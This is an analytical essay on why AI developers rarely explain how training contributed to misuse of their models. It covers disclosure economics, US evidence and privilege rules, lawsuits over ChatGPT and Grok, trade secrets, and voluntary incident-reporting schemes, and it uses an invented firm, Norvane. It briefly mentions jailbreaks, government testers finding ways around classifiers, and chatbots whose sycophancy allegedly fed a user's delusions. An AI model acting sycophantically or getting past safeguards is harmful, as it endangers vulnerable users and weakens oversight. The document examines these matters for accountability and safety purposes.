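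A reader as sceptical as Milgrom's buyer would wonder about what Anthropic left out, such as how it had trained Claude to respond to the requests that succeeded. But Milgrom's result on full disclosure assumes that the buyer can detect any withholding, and he leaves open what happens when the buyer can't. Readers are less likely to notice an omission in a long report full of names and methods. Level 2 detail may therefore protect a developer better than "no comment", even when both leave out the same facts about training.

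The same report also contains an explanation that fits the theory. Anthropic says it put lighter safeguards on older models such as Claude Opus 4 because they were too weak to give a skilled user meaningful help with dangerous biology. That makes the decision look reasonable, so the explanation would have a fairly high x. Anthropic adds that it can't give the same assurance about its current models, which is much less flattering, although it could announce stronger safeguards at the same time. A company that published only what made it look good would probably have left that out.

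### Rivals, candour and selling shares

Unlike Grossman's seller, AI developers have competitors. A developer that explains itself may look worse than competitors that stay silent, although it should look better if audiences are suspicious of silence. Anthropic describes misuse of Claude at length, while xAI, DeepSeek and others scored zero on monitoring in the index by Wan and colleagues. Somebody who judges companies by headlines could easily conclude that criminals prefer Claude. If enough customers think like this, a developer loses by being the only one that speaks, and its competitors learn from its experience without disclosing anything themselves.

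Competition can lead a developer to keep even good news private. Smith expects companies to publish good news more readily when it hurts competitors than when it helps them. A developer could impress customers by announcing that its new refusal training cut fraud by 90%, but a useful account of the method would let rivals copy it. Smith also describes a theory by Alfred Wagenhofer in which firms disclose news only if it is moderately good, because very good news provokes others to act against them.

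However, a developer can earn credit for candour. Charnock and colleagues argue that disclosure gives outsiders a record to check later claims against, and that a company may want people to see it as "best in class". OpenAI got some of this credit when Willison compared its second account of the GPT-4o problem to a good post-mortem. Credit lowers c. If Norvane could expect credit worth 0.15, c would fall from 0.2 to 0.05, the threshold would fall to 0.1, and Norvane would explain.

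Smith cites research by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma which found that company managers forecast bad results more often than theories of voluntary disclosure can explain. He suggests that some managers want a reputation for openness and others fear lawsuits. Both reasons could apply to AI developers, but honesty is easier to reward in forecasts, because investors find out within months whether a manager was telling the truth.

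A planned share sale makes it harder to predict what a developer will do. When Anthropic published its September report, it was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time that autumn. Investors' opinions matter more than usual at such a moment, so an embarrassing explanation and being caught hiding one would both do more harm. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, find that when firms can be sued for withholding bad news, they volunteer less good news, presumably because investors already take silence as a good sign. Anthropic's report shows that a developer can still disclose misuse before a share sale. It is weaker evidence about disclosing how a model was trained, because stories of criminals whom Anthropic caught might reassure investors, while an account of mistakes in training would more likely worry them.

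### Whether audiences punish silence

Unravelling requires an audience that assumes the worst about silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in laboratory experiments in which one player decided whether to reveal private information to another. Players revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence. The players who withheld information had mostly predicted this correctly, so their silence was a sensible choice.

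Even a partly trusting audience makes a large difference. Suppose disclosure is free and everyone knows that the developer has the facts, but half the audience reads nothing into silence and values a silent developer at 0.5. The other half reasons correctly and values it at T/2. The threshold is then T = 0.25 + T/4, or one third. Norvane, at 0.3, is below this threshold, so it would stay silent even under these conditions.

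Feedback is important for learning how suspicious to be of a silent developer, and the public gets little of it when a model is misused. Players in an experiment can learn after each round what the other person was hiding, but the public seldom finds out what a developer knew about the model's training.

Field evidence is less direct. Smith lists studies of companies that withheld information they clearly had, for example by blacking out parts of contracts they had to file or by refusing to give figures on calls with investors. These companies stayed silent even before expert audiences with money at stake, which suggests that silence often hurts a company less than speaking would, though the studies don't measure the penalty for silence itself. Among 962 AI incidents, Richards and colleagues found only five official replies that companies had made on their own initiative. This is what one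 would expect if silence did companies little harm, but also if explanations were burdensome or developers seldom knew the cause. None of this research measures whether customers leave an AI developer that won't explain itself.

### Haste and unclear responsibility

Many silences probably come from confusion rather than calculation, because the people who trained a model, the people who investigate abuse and the people who answer journalists may hardly speak to each other. OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face incident looks more like the work of several groups than of one strategist. Different staff saw warning signs weeks apart without preventing the attack, and the company later gave two accounts of the agents' motives on the same day.

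Haste can explain a developer's silence in the first days, but it is a much weaker explanation months later. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own models were involved until four days after Hugging Face's announcement, so it could not have explained anything before then. Anthropic's September report, however, covers operations from as early as December 2025, and its accounts of three of them all leave out Claude's training. If haste had caused the omissions, they would probably vary from case to case. Their consistency suggests a policy or a habit, and a habit can persist without anyone considering the alternatives.

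Divided responsibility can also lead a company to stay silent even if nobody planned it. If the lawyers, the security team and the press office must all approve a statement, whoever expects it to do the most harm may decide, and the researchers who would get credit for candour cannot overrule them. The company then acts as if explaining would be more harmful than most of its staff believe.

The objection limits the theory because outsiders almost never learn what explanation a silent developer could have given, so they can't check whether it was worse than the ones other developers gave. The theory is therefore more useful for identifying when silence does a developer little harm than for explaining why a particular developer chose it.

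But the theory still applies when there is confusion inside a company. A press officer who has never met the post-training team can truthfully tell a reporter that she doesn't know why the model complied, even if others at the company do. As long as reporters can't tell whether the company knows, it gets the benefit of the doubt.

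## Legal exposure, trade secrets and the secrecy of safeguards

A company can't easily tell a US court that it doesn't know why its model complied, even if its press officer can truthfully say to a reporter that she doesn't. In discovery, before trial, each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. In federal courts, the opponent can require a company to name a witness to speak for it, and the company must prepare that witness with what its staff collectively know. The Fifth Circuit appeals court explained in *Brazos River Authority v. GE Ionics, Inc* (2006), a case about water-treatment equipment, that this prevents a company from sending one employee after another who each claim not to know.

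A developer's lawyers have to treat any explanation of training as possible evidence. Developers also withhold training details to protect trade secrets and to avoid helping others misuse their models. These concerns are genuine, but they don't account for everything developers usually leave out.

### How a public explanation becomes evidence

US courts generally exclude hearsay, which the *Federal Rules of Evidence* define as a statement made outside the current trial that a party offers to prove its content is true. Rule 801(d)(2) exempts statements offered against the party responsible for them. For a company, these include its own statements, statements it has adopted, statements by people it authorised to speak on the subject, and statements its employees made, while employed, about matters within the scope of their jobs.

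The invented company Norvane began its level 5 answer with "In January we told raters to mark down refusals." A lawyer for the eleven fraud victims could read that sentence to a jury as proof. Norvane couldn't use its own flattering statements in the same way, because the hearsay exemption covers statements only when they are offered against the party that made them. It would normally have to call a witness, whom the victims' lawyer could cross-examine. Rule 106 helps Norvane a little, because if the lawyer quotes one sentence, Norvane can insist that the jury also hear any other part that in fairness belongs with it.

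So a published explanation is more useful to a company's opponents than to the company. But the exemption for employees also covers internal messages. If Norvane's trainers discussed the instruction by email, the victims can demand the emails and use them as evidence too, even if the company tells the public nothing.

Getting internal documents before a jury can still take a long fight. In the federal trial over whether Meta designed its social networks to addict children, Meta's lawyers objected to many internal documents on hearsay and scope-of-employment grounds. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge nixes Meta's attempts to quash star witness, key evidence* (2026), the judge let the states show jurors some of their evidence in opening statements anyway. She had also ordered Meta to hand over data linking some documents to particular people. An opponent would have much less trouble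 using a signed company blog post as evidence.

To illustrate the legal cost with invented numbers, suppose the victims' claims are worth $10 million. The victims win 60% of the time if the jury hears about the instruction to raters and 20% of the time if it doesn't. If Norvane stays silent, they sue 30% of the time, and discovery uncovers the instruction in 75% of those suits. Norvane's expected loss is then 0.3 × (0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2) × $10 million, or $1.5 million.

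If Norvane publishes and the chance of a suit doubles to 60%, the expected loss rises to 0.6 × 0.6 × $10 million, or $3.6 million. If publishing didn't make a suit more likely, the expected loss would be only $1.8 million. Most of the extra cost therefore comes from prompting people to sue rather than from giving them evidence. Once the victims have already sued, publishing raises the expected loss from $5 million to $6 million, which is a much smaller increase proportionally. The legal argument for silence is therefore strongest before victims know they have a claim, which is also when silence harms them most.

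### Why announcing a fix is safer than explaining the cause

Under Rule 407, if a company takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely, a court can't admit evidence of that measure to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect in the product or its design, or the need for a warning. The court can admit it for other purposes, such as challenging a witness's credibility or proving that a precaution was feasible, if the company disputes that it was.

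The main purpose of the rule is to avoid discouraging repairs. *A Proposal to Amend Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence* describes doubts about whether it has this effect, because few people may know the rule exists, and companies already have a reason to make repairs, since leaving a danger in place risks greater liability for the next injury.

The protection for later measures covers only part of what Norvane said. Norvane's release of a retrained model counts as a later measure, but the January instruction doesn't, because it came before the fraud. Courts disagree about whether the protection covers analyses of the cause, such as Norvane's finding that refusals had fallen from 94% to 61%.

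In the Brazos River case, a Texas water authority sued the maker of desalination equipment after poor water quality and several fires. The trial judge excluded documents about the manufacturer's investigations of its own components, and the jury found for the manufacturer. The Fifth Circuit ordered a new trial, partly because of those exclusions. It reasoned that only a change the company actually makes, not the investigation itself, can make an accident less likely, so Rule 407 did not bar discussions of the cause. But the court declined to rule that reports on past accidents are always admissible, and Massachusetts notes that its courts have extended the rule to exclude the results of a defendant's investigation.

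The same ruling creates a risk for any developer that puts all the blame on the user. The manufacturer had argued that the water authority's poor maintenance caused the fires, and the court held that evidence of later fixes could be used to rebut this. If Norvane claimed that the fraudster alone was responsible, a court might likewise let the fraud victims show that the retrained model refused such requests.

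Rule 407 also doesn't cover changes that a government ordered or changes made before the injury in question. Developers update their models frequently, so a fix that follows one person's injury often precedes another's. For example, OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update in spring 2025, so the rule wouldn't cover the withdrawal in a lawsuit about a death that August.

State rules can differ from the federal one. *Rule 407 Texas Rules of Evidence* lets a court admit a manufacturer's written notice to a purchaser about a defect as proof of the defect. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures* excludes later fixes as proof of a product defect, much as the federal rule does. But California's Supreme Court allowed such evidence in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) for strict liability claims, where the injured person needn't prove negligence.

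In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions. His estate sued OpenAI in federal court, and hers sued in a California state court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a judge allowed both suits to continue. If OpenAI has changed how it trains its models since the deaths, the state jury might hear about the change as evidence of a defect, while the federal jury might not.

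### Whether lawyers can keep an internal review private

A company can try to keep its own investigation out of discovery. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications with lawyers about legal advice. The work-product doctrine ordinarily protects documents that a party or its representatives prepared because they expected litigation.

Capital One, an American bank, relied on work-product protection after a data breach that affected about 100 million people in the United States. It hired outside lawyers the day after it confirmed the breach, and they hired the security company Mandiant to investigate and report to them. Customers sued and demanded the report. In May 2020 a magistrate judge ordered the bank to hand it over, and a district judge upheld the order in June.

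Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm's Incident Response Report* (2020) explains the two-part test. The first part was met because litigation was a real likelihood when Mandiant wrote the report. But the bank also had to show that Mandiant would not have produced a substantially similar report without the prospect of litigation, and it failed to do so. It already had a contract with Mandiant for the same services and had first paid for them from a budget for business-critical expenses. It had also given the report to its regulators, its auditor and about 50 employees outside its legal department. Hogan Lovells' *Cyber investigations and privilege* describes the ruling as one of several in which courts have closely examined similar claims.

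An AI developer would often fail the same test. After an incident, it usually searches its training records to repair the model, and it would do so even if nobody sued. Privilege wouldn't protect the underlying facts anyway. Norvane might be able to withhold a memo from its lawyers about the raters, but a witness asked what Norvane had told the raters would still have to answer.

The judge noted that companies can use separate investigation teams or separate contracts to protect a report written for their lawyers. Sullivan & Cromwell also suggests that a company consider whether it needs a written report at all and limit who reads it outside the legal department. This may be sound legal advice, but it could keep engineers from learning what went wrong with a model before they train the next one.

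The Capital One ruling also gives developers a reason not to share reviews with regulators. The court treated the report's circulation to auditors and regulators as evidence that the bank had wanted it for ordinary business purposes. A developer that shares a review with an outside investigator might therefore weaken its claim to keep the review from plaintiffs. It can reduce this risk by preparing a separate factual account for the investigator, but plaintiffs may eventually get that account.

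### *Raine v. OpenAI*

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI that August. In *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint*, they claim that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI was negligent and failed to warn users. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

How OpenAI wanted its models to behave is central to the case. The family alleges that OpenAI relaxed its rules on conversations about suicide and self-harm. Their evidence includes the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. According to Futurism, they point to changes in May 2024 and February 2025. TIME (2025) reported that the family's lawyers now accuse OpenAI of intentional misconduct rather than reckless indifference, and that they will have to prove OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded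 them.

A developer's lawyer could reasonably conclude that OpenAI would have been safer if it had never published the Model Spec. The document let the family describe a change in policy before discovery gave them any internal records. But discovery could have produced the same rules later, and the published version also lets OpenAI show what else it told its models to do. The rules prove only what OpenAI intended, so the family must still show how OpenAI used them in training and whether they changed what ChatGPT wrote to Adam.

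OpenAI's defence gives it a further reason not to discuss training. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that the company attributes the death, as far as it has any "cause", to Adam's "misuse" and improper use of ChatGPT. OpenAI notes that its terms forbid users from seeking advice on self-harm. It also says that ChatGPT urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The family's lawyer replies that Adam used the product as OpenAI had programmed it to work. The court therefore has to decide, among other things, whether this was misuse or a malfunction, and a statement that post-training had made ChatGPT too accommodating would help the family's case.

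Even so, in August 2025, the month of the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that its model's safety training can weaken in long conversations, as reported in News' *ChatGPT accused in the suicide of a young man* (2025). The model might first direct a user to a helpline and later fail to do so. This is a level 3 answer, because OpenAI named no training decision. The statement shows that a developer can discuss a weakness in training while a family is suing it, though the family can now quote what it said.

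The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists Raine as one of 12 cases that a San Francisco court is handling together after a January 2026 hearing. No internal training records from these cases appear to have become public so far. Even if discovery produces such records, the public may not see them, because courts can seal sensitive material. Adam's chat logs are understandably already under seal.

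### Grok, the shootings and the state lawsuits

Women have also sued xAI over sexual deepfakes of them that Grok produced. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a federal judge in California refused to pause the proposed class action or move it to Texas. The ruling did not decide anything about training, but the women's lawyers have good reason to ask what xAI filtered out of its training data, because removing sexual images makes such deepfakes harder to produce. If they ask in discovery, xAI will have to answer or object.

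Some plaintiffs have had to guess at the cause. The widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University claims that ChatGPT either failed to connect the warning signs or was "never properly designed to recognize the threat", according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. A level 4 or 5 answer might show which of these two faults, if either, was real.

Other lawsuits over violence depend on questions that have little to do with training. In the suits over a mass shooting in Canada, OpenAI argues that it shouldn't have the same duty as a psychotherapist to warn the authorities about a credible threat (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). A complete account of refusal training would do little to help a court decide whether OpenAI has that duty.

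Oregon's lawsuit of November 2026 shows that saying little about training doesn't keep a developer out of court. The state demands at least $2 billion from OpenAI and alleges that the company "deliberately engineered" ChatGPT to hook users, partly through sycophantic responses. Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of misleading parents about safety. It quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that people rely on ChatGPT too much, and cites outside tests in which a version for teenagers gave no source of help in 25% of the cases that called for one. Oregon could make these claims without an explanation of how the model was trained. OpenAI's earlier account of the sycophantic GPT-4o, which described a mistake, may help the company answer the claim that it acted deliberately, although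 it would need witnesses to prove the mistake.

Lawsuits justify careful wording and some delay, since a hasty explanation may be wrong and the company will be held to it in court. They are a poor reason for permanent silence, because the same facts can come out in a suit. They also don't justify refusing to talk to regulators or investigators, though those conversations carry some risk. A company can talk to victims in settlement negotiations, because Rule 408 bars courts from using what it says there to prove a disputed claim. The rule has an exception in criminal cases for some negotiations with public authorities. Norvane could tell its victims about the raters while negotiating compensation, but the public might never hear of it.

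### What counts as a trade secret

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects business and technical information if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and the information is valuable because it isn't known to people who could profit from using or revealing it. The law lets the owner sue somebody who steals or misuses the secret. Trade secret status explains why a company would rather not discuss a training method, but the law doesn't forbid the company to publish its own information.

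The proportions of a developer's training data could easily qualify as a trade secret, and so could the design of its rewards, since a rival could copy both and skip many expensive experiments. Knowledge of what doesn't work can be valuable too. If Norvane spent months discovering that a certain reward makes models too compliant, competitors would benefit from avoiding that mistake. This is a problem for anyone who wants a level 5 answer, because the failed training choice may be what the company wants to protect.

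A skipped safety test is much harder to justify as a trade secret. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), the Raine family's original complaint alleged that Altman brought forward the release of GPT-4o to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible". In another case, Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) alleges that OpenAI intentionally curtailed safety testing. Either allegation, if true, would embarrass OpenAI, but knowing it would not help a competitor build a better model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) includes testing before release among the subjects on which the public lacks information.

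Secrets are also hard to recover once a competitor has them. xAI sued OpenAI over confidential information from former xAI employees, and a federal judge dismissed the case in June 2026 without allowing xAI to try again. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* explains that xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information. The ruling could make a developer more careful about what it discloses.

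A trade secret can survive if its owner shares it only with people who must keep it confidential. Courts routinely issue protective orders that limit who may see a document and what they may do with it, and an investigator can sign a confidentiality agreement. Trade secrecy therefore justifies sharing exact data mixtures and reward designs only with regulators or trusted investigators. Developers can still tell the public the outline, such as "we rewarded the model for refusing less often", which competitors could probably have guessed.

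### Copyright and the training data

Developers have another reason to be vague about data, because a statement that a model learned from particular books could help their writers sue. Berg (2026) reports in *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split* that writers, including the journalist John Carreyrou, must pursue claims against Anthropic, Apple, Google, Perplexity, Nvidia and xAI in separate lawsuits. If one of these companies published a detailed explanation after a misuse case, it could appear in a copyright suit unrelated to the misuse.

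This concern matters most when the suspected cause is in the pretraining data. If a model gave dangerous advice it had learned from a textbook, naming the textbook might lead its publisher to sue. The developer could instead say that it had failed to remove a certain category of material. It could name the book to an investigator in confidence, although a court might still order it to give the publisher the same information.

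Copyright has little to do with most decisions in post-training. Norvane wrote its own instruction to raters, so no author could claim that the instruction copied a book. A developer that cites copyright to avoid all questions about training is applying the argument too broadly, and laws that require developers to publish some information about training data also limit what it can keep secret.

### When secrecy protects the next victim

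Precise details of a safeguard can help people get around it. Charnock and colleagues distinguish alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards that catch particular violations. They argue that describing alignment practices will generally not reveal specific weaknesses, while describing safeguards could.

The next fraudster could learn from Norvane's level 3 answer to leave out suspicious links, since those were all its fraud filter had looked for. He could learn from the level 5 answer, about the raters, that the model refuses less than it used to, but he could also find that out by trying it. The more complete explanation may therefore be safer to publish, and the security argument is weaker for training decisions than for filters.

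A developer can explain that its refusal training covered too narrow a range of requests without publishing the exact list of requests it used. That list would show what the trainers had forgotten, and a motivated person could look for the gaps.

Secrecy can also hide weaknesses from people who would help fix them. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to non-public versions of their classifiers. The testers found several ways around the protections, and the companies used the findings to strengthen them. A METR employee spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its internal agents and also found new weaknesses. In both cases, outsiders could examine the details without those details being revealed to potential attackers.

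Software security has a well-established way to warn the public about flaws while limiting the help this gives attackers. Whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the company, which fixes it before the details are published. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for software flaws, normally gives a company 90 days to fix one. If the company meets the deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details so that users can install the fix. In 2025 the team also began to publicly announce its reports within about a week of making them, without giving technical details.

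A developer could do something similar after misuse. It could immediately say that it is looking for a cause in training and set a date for its explanation. It could then publish the explanation once it has replaced the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

This practice fits AI models imperfectly. A software patch can close a particular hole, but retraining usually makes a harmful answer less likely rather than impossible. Other developers may have trained their models in the same way, so an explanation could expose products that haven't been fixed yet. Developers who are allowed to wait for a complete fix might never publish an explanation. A fixed deadline would prevent this, with exceptions for details that remain dangerous and that an independent investigator has examined.

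The table applies the trade-secret and security arguments to particular facts. Its entries are judgements, and a court or security expert might disagree with some of them.

| Fact about the model | Plausible trade secret? | Useful to the next abuser? | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mixture of training data | Yes | Rarely | Regulator or investigator only |
| Exact design of the rewards | Yes | Sometimes | Outline in public, details in confidence |
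| General instruction to raters about refusals | Hardly | Slightly | Publish |
| Exact gap in a filter | Perhaps | Yes, until repaired | Publish after the repair |
| Refusal rates before and after an update | Hardly | Slightly | Publish |
| A skipped safety test | Hardly | Only if it reveals an open weakness | Publish, after a repair if necessary |

The developer usually decides which facts belong in which row, and it has an interest in calling embarrassing facts dangerous or proprietary. OpenAI cited intellectual property when it removed context about training from METR's investigation, and readers could not tell whether that was the real reason. An investigator who had seen the full text could at least tell them whether the missing passages changed the explanation.

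## Voluntary commitments on incident reporting

Developers could give up some of that discretion by promising in advance what they will report after an incident. Since 2023, the largest developers have made many safety promises to governments, to each other and in their own documents. These promises are voluntary, so a company that breaks one mostly risks its reputation.

Someone who wants to know how a misused model was trained can check whether each commitment covers misuse, whom the developer must tell, and whether the developer must give a cause or describe the training. The last two are almost never required. Norvane could make and keep almost all of these commitments without ever mentioning its instruction to raters.

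### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to a list of commitments with the Biden White House. Eight more joined that September. They promised to test new models for misuse and other dangers before release, and to publish each major model's capabilities and limitations. They also promised to work towards sharing information about safety risks with governments and each other, and to encourage outsiders to report weaknesses. The commitments did not require a company that discovered a real fraud to report it to anyone.

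In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks describing how they would judge the most severe risks of their models and what they would do if a model became too dangerous. They agreed to be open about how they applied these frameworks, unless this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree that outweighed the benefit. They also agreed to give more detail to governments and other trusted parties. Norvane could probably withhold its rating instructions under the commercial exception, and the Seoul text would not have required it to report the fraud.

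Later promises have largely replaced both lists. Their main results are the safety frameworks and a channel that some of the companies use to share information.

### Two schemes at the OECD

In 2023 the Group of Seven agreed on the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for AI developers. Developers that follow it watch for misuse after release, keep records of incidents and share information about them. Since February 2025 the OECD has run a reporting framework for the code, in which developers answer a questionnaire and the OECD publishes the answers. The questions about incidents concern a developer's procedures, so Norvane could truthfully write that it investigates serious incidents and informs others where appropriate, without describing any incident.

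The OECD's common form for incident reports, from the same month, does deal with individual events. However, no developer has to use this template, and its fields on training data and the model are optional. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the form distinguishes an AI system that directly caused an incident from one that contributed to it. This distinction would suit the Norvane case well, since the company could admit that its model contributed to the fraud without taking the blame for the man who committed it.

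### How sharing works in the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit supported by the AI industry, with six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Sharing safety information was part of its mandate from its launch in July 2023, but its members did not sign an agreement to do so until March 2025, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

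Suppose staff at a member company discover a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards) that makes their model write malicious software. They first check whether the agreement covers the jailbreak. The agreement covers weaknesses in models, threats such as particular attackers and their methods, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. It focuses on national security and public safety, especially chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. The jailbreak probably qualifies, but Norvane's scam letters probably wouldn't, even if Norvane were a member.

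The company then sends the jailbreak to the other members through the Forum's confidential channel. The Forum has set up legal and technical protections so that members keep their intellectual property and don't break antitrust law, which restricts what competitors may agree on.

The companies that receive the jailbreak can use it only for purposes related to safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine such purposes. For example, a company may add the jailbreak to its safety tests, or use it to generate training examples that teach its own model to refuse. According to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, it also turns shared material into common resources, including test datasets and guidance on prompts that could have either harmless or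 harmful uses.

Members could also share training explanations through the same channel. If one member found that a certain reward made its model help attackers, the others could use that finding when training their own models. But most of the Forum's examples of weaknesses are attacks, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning (planting harmful examples in a model's training data). Its public descriptions don't mention any duty to explain why a model complied.

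### Why the public sees little of it

The Forum argues that sharing depends on trust, and that companies will share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or losing out to competitors. The Forum also has a good reason not to publish dangerous material such as a collection of working jailbreaks, which would be very useful to criminals.

The Frontier Model Forum publishes little about its information-sharing scheme. *FMF Information Sharing*, its public page on the scheme, lists three updates between March 2025 and May 2026. In them the Forum reports that sharing has led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but it doesn't name an incident or say how many reports members have exchanged. It could publish a yearly count for each category without helping an attacker, and the public would then know roughly how often members use the scheme.

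Governments don't automatically get this information either. In slides for a government workshop in May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum said it has no role in mandatory incident reporting. It wants to keep voluntary sharing between companies separate from mandatory reporting, because a company that had to file an official report whenever it warned a competitor might stop warning competitors. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's director asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when information they volunteer to an agency could become public.

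These concerns are reasonable, and they also suit the Forum's members. The agreement lets a member share information that could help a competitor's safety team while keeping it out of the newspapers, where it could embarrass the member. The Forum plans to admit other developers to the scheme and is exploring what it could share with governments, but it plans to publish only tools and general lessons more widely.

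### What the companies' own frameworks promise

Sidhu and colleagues surveyed the safety and security frameworks of 11 developers in the first half of 2026. They looked only at published texts, so a company may do more than its framework shows. About half the developers describe a dedicated process for responding to and investigating incidents. Eight clearly offer bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws.

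OpenAI monitors how people use its models so that it can catch hostile users. It also has a platform for reporting incidents. Its framework mentions a plan for responding to incidents but gives no operational details.

Anthropic's commitments are more specific. It pays people who report jailbreaks, keeps logs where it needs them to review past use, and gives employees three ways to raise safety concerns, one of them anonymous. These measures could help it reconstruct how someone misused Claude.

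Google DeepMind lists safety fine-tuning, monitoring, account moderation and user verification among the safeguards it may use. This wording lets it choose which ones to apply.

**Meta** focuses on assessing risks before release. Sidhu and colleagues found no mention of a reporting channel, user monitoring or a process for investigating incidents.

xAI describes real-time monitoring and filters for requests about weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism. Employees can anonymously report that the company isn't following its own framework.

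Most of these provisions let users, researchers and employees tell the developer about a problem, but according to the survey, none of the five commits to telling the public what caused it. The frameworks also deal mainly with catastrophic risks, so a case like Norvane's, in which eleven people lose money to a fraudster, would normally come under a company's ordinary usage rules.

### The White House accord of September 2026

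On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers. Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevent them from hacking into systems. An internal team will check that these controls work. An independent outside auditor will also check them, and an independent committee of the company's board will receive the reports.

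Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories didn't agree on a common auditor or testing method. They will meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring warns that this could raise antitrust concerns, and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over an alleged agreement between developers to slow AI development.

The accord could help a company learn about its own mistakes. If Norvane had signed, its internal team might have noticed the fall in refusals on the fraud test, and the auditor might have told the board, which would then have had to make sure somebody fixed the problem. But Norvane would have kept every promise in the accord even if it told its victims and the public nothing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the message to the companies partly as "police yourselves".

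The companies have since agreed on deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that after a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies would set up the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December. They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold the first board committee meetings by the same day. These deadlines make it possible to check whether a company has kept its promises, provided it announces the result, but they don't require anyone to publish the auditors' findings.

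### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI had made a potentially stronger promise two weeks before the accord. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company. ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026) that Altman had pledged to do the same at OpenAI.

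An embedded evaluator could see training decisions as the company makes them, which might settle many questions that are hard to answer afterwards. METR's brief investigation at OpenAI, by contrast, did not cover training. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic has given METR existing internal documents for a review of the risk that its models might sabotage its work, and has answered METR's questions. An evaluator who is there all year would depend less on what the company chooses to hand over.

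It is unclear how far either company has carried out its pledge. The auditors they agreed to hire under the accord may be the same people as the evaluators, but checking whether controls work is a narrower job than following how a model is trained. What outside readers learn depends largely on what the evaluators may publish. If the company can remove whatever it considers proprietary, as OpenAI did with METR's report, even a well-informed evaluator may be unable to explain a misuse case in public.

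### Whether companies keep their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on the 2023 commitments. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was only a little over half. The scores depend on what companies had made public, so a company that kept a promise without disclosing it would have lost points. Low scores are still a fair criticism, because the commitments were partly meant to reassure the public.

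The companies kept their promise to create a forum, though they took 20 months after the launch to agree on how to share information. OpenAI and Anthropic have published threat reports, and the Forum has helped alert researchers at other member companies to findings the two had published.

Companies were also late in keeping other promises. xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and said a final version would follow within three months, but did not publish it until August. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a report on its safety tests some weeks later. That summer, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments.

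Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped this pledge when it rewrote its framework in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A company can change its framework's provisions on incidents in the same way, though it would probably have to explain the change.

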